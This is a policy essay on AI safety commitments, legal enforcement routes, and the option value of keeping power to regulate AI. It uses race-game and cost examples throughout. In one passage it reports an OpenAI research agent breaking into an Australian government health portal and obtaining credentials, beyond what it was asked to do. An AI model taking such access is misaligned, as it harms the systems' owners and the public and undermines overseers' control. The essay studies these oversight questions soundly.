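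In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One of the principles is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer that offers to slow down if everybody else does gives up nothing until everybody else accepts. The offer is still useful to a legislature, because a company that has said it would accept a limit on all developers will find it awkward to lobby against one.

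### A race with and without penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use a simple model to study when such pledges work. Two developers race toward a prize *B*, which takes about *W* rounds to reach. In each round, a developer acts either safely, which costs *c* and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, *s*. The two also share a smaller benefit, *b*, in every round, in proportion to their speeds. With probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, a disaster wipes out everything an unsafe developer has gained.

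Averaged over the rounds, two safe developers each receive

*B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c*,

and two unsafe ones each receive

(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2).

If only one developer is unsafe, it finishes first and takes the whole prize. The paper's example values are *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. With a 50% chance of disaster, the first developer's payoffs are as follows.

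| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both rush and each gets a payoff of 38.5. Each would get 51 if both were careful.

At these speeds the conflict arises only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers tend to be cautious without outside intervention. Below it, both developers do better by rushing, and Han and colleagues think a regulator that punished them would sacrifice useful innovation. But early in a technology's life, the regulator can't tell which range the risk falls in.

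One proposal lets two competing AI developers choose, before the race begins, whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A rival or an outside institution can then punish a developer that pledges and then rushes, but not one that refused to pledge.

Without the punishment, a pledge achieves nothing, because a developer gains by lying. A developer that lies gets 76.2, one that keeps its word gets 51, and an honest developer that trusted a liar gets 0.6. The penalty therefore has to exceed the 25.2 gained by lying, just as the penalty in the publishing game had to exceed 10.

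In the paper by Han and colleagues, the penalty for cheating is a loss of speed. In one version, the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, while the developer that punishes it slows only from 1 to 0.7 and so pulls ahead. In another, the honest developer drops from 1 to 0 when it punishes, while the cheat keeps moving. An outside institution can punish without falling behind because it isn't in the race. Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, pledges backed by punishment from either a developer or an institution lead to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk.

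Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles one of the paper's strategies, in which a developer acts safely only if its rival also commits to do so. That strategy also includes punishing a rival that breaks its commitment, but neither Anthropic's policy nor the OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses provide for punishment.

The model doesn't count harm to the public, an important omission for advanced AI. A disaster in it hurts only the developer that took the risk. At a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers each expect 61.6, compared with 51 if both are safe, so rushing is the better choice in the model. But if the race carries a single 20% chance of a disaster that also harms the public, society does better when both are careful, as long as that harm is greater than 106, roughly what two safe developers would earn between them. A pandemic would do far more harm than that.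 The case for leaving honest risk-takers alone therefore fails for the worst dangers, even if it works for ordinary products.

The developers in the model also learn by copying whoever did best in earlier races, but the race to build the most powerful AI may happen only once. The power shift could make the prize outgrow any penalty that was large enough to deter developers at the start.

### What can turn a promise into a duty

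Several bodies of American law can punish a developer for breaking its word. Most of them leave it free to change its mind.

| Route | Who can sue | For what | Whether the developer can rewrite the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Ignoring its own published framework, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | Yes, if it publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days |
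| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Similar breaches | Yes, if it publishes the change |
| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Deceptive statements that matter to buyers | Yes, for the future |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | Yes, if it doesn't mislead investors about the change |
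| Contract | The other party | Damages, or sometimes a court order | Only as the contract allows or the other party agrees |
| Public benefit charter | Shareholders with enough stock | Directors' failure to weigh the public benefit | The board can change a safety policy; changing the charter also takes a shareholder vote |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | Breach of the agreed terms | Not on its own |

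SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a safety framework binding. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of one percent of the more than $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public. New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Fines of this size won't deter a company that stands to gain billions from a release, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

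A dispute in February 2026 showed that whether a developer has broken a promise can depend on how the promise is worded. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. The Midas Project couldn't sue, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Even if a court had adopted the stricter reading, OpenAI could have rewritten the passage before its next release.

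A developer can also choose which of its promises to put in a legally binding document. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin complained that the compliance document contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. If Anthropic broke the competitor clauses in its voluntary policy, California would probably have to show that the company had misled the public, which is harder than showing that it had ignored a required framework.

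Companies can also try to change the laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in 2026 it shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz.

Consumer protection law covers promises that no statute required. In 2002 California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. California voters have since limited such lawsuits to people who lost money or property. A subscriber to Anthropic's chatbot would have to argue that the company's promise to pause was a reason for subscribing, and that they lost money or property because the company broke it.

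The FTC doesn't have to prove a loss, but a company often pays little or nothing for its first broken promise. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine. It paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order from that settlement.

The FTC has also acted against a company that rewrote a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, told customers it wouldn't share their personal details, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. Under a 2004 settlement, it had to give up the rental income. The case suggests that a company can't apply new terms to people who gave it something under the old ones. A promise to pause is harder to protect this way, since the public gives nothing in return for it.

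Since Anthropic went public, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a seriously misleading statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

But securities law mainly rewards companies for disclosing risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an investor who read that can hardly claim to have expected a safe product. Investors also recover only what they lose on their shares. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its share price rose, they would have no loss to recover, however much danger the breach created for everyone else.

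A contract would bind a developer much more firmly than a promise, because one side can't rewrite it alone. Microsoft's rights depend partly on whether OpenAI has built human-level AI, so the two companies agreed in an October 2025 contract that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim by OpenAI. Developers could sign a similar contract to pause together, with outside experts judging whether each had complied. They would need legal advice first, since competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. The parties could also agree to cancel the contract, and the people it was meant to protect would usually have no say.

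A person harmed by an AI system doesn't need a contract to sue, unless a liability shield blocks the suit. Hiscott and Hendrycks mention new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. In such a case, the developer's published framework could help show which precautions it knew were reasonable.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. In a listed company, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if they together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, but the public can't. Courts also defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve, so directors could probably defend either a pause or a refusal to pause. The charter is therefore a poor way to force a company to keep a promise,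 but it helps a board that wants to keep one, because shareholders would struggle to punish it for giving up profits.

OpenAI made firmer commitments when it restructured in October 2025. It began as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to block the change. In return for their consent, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not profit, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board kept the power to halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. The officials can sue if the company abolishes the committee or ignores its orders, but the agreement doesn't specify when the committee must stop a release.

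## Whether binding non-regulation would make the transition to advanced AI safer

Like a company's safety promises, a government's promise not to regulate AI has to hold even when new evidence about the technology emerges. Supporters of a learning period expect that evidence to lead to better rules. Economists have shown that the value of waiting for evidence depends partly on being free to act on it later, and a binding promise can remove that freedom.

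### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, study activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a planner who can preserve a tract of land or irreversibly develop it, now or later. The planner doesn't yet know what each use will be worth but will find out before the later decision.

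Take a valley that will turn out to be worth either 50 or 150 in its natural state, with equal chances, or 100 with a dam in it. A planner who has to decide on today's information expects 100 either way. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it proves to be worth 150 and build the dam if it doesn't, which yields 125 on average. The extra 25 is the option value. In general it is

E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]},

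where *B*(0, θ) is the later benefit of preserved land, *B*(1, θ) is the later benefit of developed land, θ is the fact that nobody knows yet, and E means the average over the possibilities. Option value is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. But Fisher points out that postponing a decision is worth something only if the planner learns by waiting, and that the information is worth something only if the planner is still free to choose when it arrives.

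Arrow and Fisher used the argument to support restricting the risky activity, because development couldn't be undone. ICLE uses it to support delaying rules, on the grounds that rules are hard to undo. This is a legitimate use of the idea. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for instance when a company has to buy equipment with only one use. But a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, whereas Congress can repeal a rule. Option value favors whichever choice is easier to undo, and for the gravest dangers that is usually adopting a rule.

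### When waiting beats a rule

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do harm of 100 unless a rule prevents it, and the rule costs 15.

A government that makes the rule now pays 15 whether or not the system is dangerous. One that waits pays nothing if the system is safe. If the system is dangerous, the danger shows in time with probability *r*, and the government then makes the rule for 15. Otherwise the public suffers the harm of 100. The average cost of waiting is therefore

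0.2 × (15*r* + 100(1 − *r*)) = 20 − 17*r*.

| Chance that danger shows in time (*r*) | Wait, free to act later | Make the rule now | Promise never to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 15 | 20 |
| About 0.29 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 15 | 20 |

This supports ICLE more than it may appear to, because waiting beats an immediate rule whenever *r* is above about 0.29. A government can miss the danger two times in three and still be right to wait. But better warnings don't improve the last column. If a promise forbids the government to act on what it learns, *r* is in effect zero and waiting leads to a loss of 20, even if officials see the danger years ahead. Waiting is valuable because the government can act later, and a fully binding promise removes that option.

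The result also depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even value of *r* would rise to about 0.99. A government could then justify waiting only if it was almost certain to see the danger in time.

Even 0.29 may be harder to reach than it sounds, because somebody has to notice the danger, and the government has to hear about it and act before the harm occurs. If these three steps have chances of 80%, 70% and 50%, *r* is 0.28, slightly too low to justify waiting.

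### How much warning to expect

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Step | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
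| The agent gets into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | About September 19 | 92 |
| The government announces its response | November 10 | 144 |
| The government plans to introduce an AI safety law | 2027 | At least 196 |

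The longest delay before the government learned of the breach was the time OpenAI took to notice it. The company found it only because it was reviewing its models' past behavior after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI had also been slow to notice the Hugging Face incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI learned of that intrusion only well after it had been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

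OpenAI's first account of the Australian breach also seems to have been incomplete. In a September email, sent to an inbox for tips from the public, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. In October, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI said the agent had obtained some.

Nobody was hurt in the breach, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The breach gave Australia a warning while doing little harm, and Australia acted on it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported plans for a new regulator. If Australia had bound itself in 2025 to make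 no AI rules for ten years, it would have received the same warning but could have done little beyond enforcing existing law.

A delay of three months matters more when the technology is changing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration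 over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

If that pace held, three years without new rules would bring as much progress as six years at the old rate. A rule that took five years to write, as the FAA expected for spaceflight, would arrive after ten years' worth of progress. This suggests that a government has less time to act than it would have had at the old rate. But the estimate covers only one company and mostly measures performance on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that dangers are arriving twice as fast.

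The finding also surprised people who study the question professionally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Winter and Bullock give an older example of how poorly institutions track fast growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or shrink, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

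Nobody can calculate *r* from one break-in and one estimate, but it probably varies a great deal between dangers. Agents that get into other people's computers leave traces, and their victims have reason to complain. Several such incidents in 2026 gave governments plenty of warning. A person using a model to make a pathogen would try to leave no trace, and the first sign might be the disease. The acceleration of AI research happens inside a few companies, and outsiders depend on those companies for most of the evidence about it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's public assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster.

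Waiting to see whether regulation is needed may be reasonable for AI that recommends loans or renews prescriptions, where mistakes show up one customer at a time. The case for waiting is much weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. A promise not to regulate any AI would apply equally to both.

### What early rules can cost

The example assumes that the rule works, costs 15 and does no other damage. Opponents of early rules have good reasons to doubt all three assumptions. If a premature rule would cost 25, never regulating, which costs 20, would be better.

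Some of that extra cost comes from rules that stay in force after their assumptions stop being true. American car safety standards require a foot-operated brake. In January 2018 General Motors asked for permission to build a self-driving car that didn't meet such standards. The regulator took 15 months to ask the public for comments, according to ICLE, and it still hadn't decided when the company withdrew the request in 2020. The standard unintentionally excluded driverless cars by assuming a human driver, and the procedure for making exceptions was too slow. A rule on AI models could go out of date much sooner than one on brakes. Frazier praises California's SB 53 for requiring regular reviews of its definitions, but calls it an outlier.

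Rules can also protect established companies. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines, and granted none of them. The 1978 deregulation act ended this restriction. Europe's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, had a milder effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the regulation took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. Concentration among those vendors had risen by 17%, largely because sites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

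These cases support Frazier's worry about incumbents, but they also show that the effect on newcomers depends largely on the kind of rule. A board that decides who may enter an industry can keep newcomers out for decades, but duties that apply only to developers spending billions of dollars, like most of those in the FRONTIER Act, are unlikely to stop a start-up.

There is less evidence that AI rules would concentrate power, partly because governments have made so few. The fear is that a state that decided who could train the most capable models could favor its friends or keep the models for itself. Winter and Bullock discuss a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will forbid private companies to work on the most powerful AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, though they doubt some of the details. Leaving AI unregulated could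 also concentrate power in a few companies, as Sanders and Schneier fear.

The evidence that governments misuse reserve powers is stronger. In 2026 the Pentagon used national security powers against Anthropic, a move Winter and Bullock consider an abuse, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Commerce officials may have had sincere reasons, but they acted without the evidence standards or time limits that a law written for the purpose could have set.

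Misuse can be added to the example as an average cost, *m*, that the public bears whenever the government keeps its powers. Waiting then costs 20 − 17*r* + *m*, so a promise never to act is better if *m* is greater than 17*r*. With good warning (*r* = 0.9), misuse would have to cost more than 15.3, which is more than the safety rule itself costs. With poor warning (*r* = 0.2), it would only have to cost more than 3.4. The libertarian case for a binding promise is therefore strongest when a government has poor warning of danger and its misuse of power does a lot of harm.

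But in both 2026 cases, officials stretched powers that Congress had granted for other purposes instead of making a new AI rule, so a ban on new AI rules would not have stopped them. The FRONTIER Act's limit on improvised restrictions targets this kind of abuse more directly.

### Promises that yield to evidence

In the example, acting on a clear warning saves 85, the harm of 100 minus the rule's cost of 15, so the government would still be willing to act if the penalty for breaking its promise were below 85. If it would gain 10 from a purely opportunistic rule, as in the publishing game, a penalty between 10 and 85 would prevent the opportunism and keep the value of waiting.

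Real warnings are seldom that clear. If the evidence suggests only a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, acting saves 35 on average, so a penalty of 40 would be enough to deter the government from acting. It would be better to cancel the penalty when the evidence is good enough. A law could try to do this with an end date, a list of events that release the government from its promise, duties to report what happens in the meantime, and a judge neither side controls, though somebody could game each of these.

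#### End dates

A short ban on regulation may do limited damage. Suppose the danger is equally likely to appear in any of the next ten years, and harm follows soon afterward. A government free to act throughout has an *r* of 0.9. A three-year ban blocks 30% of the warnings, which lowers *r* to 0.63 and raises the expected loss from waiting from 4.7 to 9.3. That is still below the loss of 15 from adopting a rule now. If Congress renews the ban once, the expected loss rises to 13.9, and a second renewal raises it to 18.5, more than the loss from adopting a rule now.

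The calculation changes if danger depends on technological progress rather than elapsed time. If progress is twice as fast as before, ten years of progress take five years, so even the original three-year ban blocks 60% of the warnings and results in a loss of 13.9. Legislators who choose a date are guessing how fast the technology will advance, and even specialists misjudged this in 2026.

Companies can lobby to renew a ban on regulation, as spaceflight companies did. They can also rush a product into wide use before the ban ends, because officials find it much harder to restrict something that hospitals and banks already depend on. Kydland and Prescott's homeowners did the same by building on the flood plain. To make this harder, Congress could let an agency draft and test rules during the ban, so that they are ready when it ends. It could also forbid renewal unless somebody has reported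 what was learned from the ban. Frazier thinks state AI laws should work like experiments, with clear objectives, measurable outcomes and open data. A ban on regulation could meet the same standard, since it is also an experiment.

#### Named triggers

A trigger is a named event that frees the government to regulate, as in an if-then rule. This deals with the calendar problem, but it makes the trigger's wording very important.

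Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause. A company that wanted to avoid meeting the threshold could dispute the earlier rate, the measure of progress or the cause.

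Whoever chooses how to analyze the data can probably choose whether the result crosses the threshold. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's own combination of benchmarks, was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company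 that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and the company declared days later that it had.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its words to avoid the threshold, since an honest company with uncertain data might have written the same sentence. But crossing this threshold had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic. If crossing it had allowed Congress to forbid a release worth billions of dollars, the company would have had far more reason to insist on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

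Officials could also game a trigger by treating a weak test result as proof of danger. A trigger would be harder to game in either direction if the response were proportional to the evidence. For example, the government might gain the right to inspect at an estimated speedup of 1.5, and the right to restrict only at a higher figure. The list of triggers also has to cover dangers that nobody has named, for example by including any incident in which a model gets out of its test environment.

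#### Reporting duties

A reporting deadline would have helped Australia, but only by shortening part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have known by about August 15 instead of September 10, 26 days earlier. The deadline would not have affected the 54 days before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, and a company can lengthen that period by not looking for breaches.

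A duty to report must therefore come with a duty to monitor, and with penalties for a company that misses what a competent one would have found. Developers could still describe a serious incident as a routine software flaw, or send so many trivial reports that nobody reads the important one.

Penalties for late reports also have to be real. Australian law already requires organizations to tell the privacy regulator about serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how well Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's email, had complied. The agency reported 165 breaches over seven years, and it had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before telling the regulator.

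#### An outside judge

Neither the developer nor the government can be trusted to decide alone whether a trigger has occurred. METR's work gives some idea of what an outside judge can add. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared later. It found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

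METR's November assessment also shows how a developer could limit an evaluator without bribing it. Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR was open about all this, but a less scrupulous evaluator might have kept quiet to be invited back.

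An official judge would need a legal right to the data, funding from someone other than the developers, and a rule against working for the developers soon after leaving the post. The judge and a few members of Congress could see the material that is redacted for the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which it could do without creating a new body.

Governments can also disable a judge by leaving seats empty. From January 2017 until March 2022, the US board that hears appeals from dismissed federal employees had too few members to decide cases. A president who wanted to keep a promise to AI companies, whatever the evidence, could disable a safety panel the same way. The law could provide that if the panel fails to rule within 30 days of a serious incident, the promise lapses for that kind of system. Under the FCC's forbearance statute, by contrast,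 a company gets the exemption it asked for if the agency misses its deadline. But a lapse rule would let a president who wanted to break the promise do so by leaving the seats empty, so the law would also have to let members serve until they are replaced.
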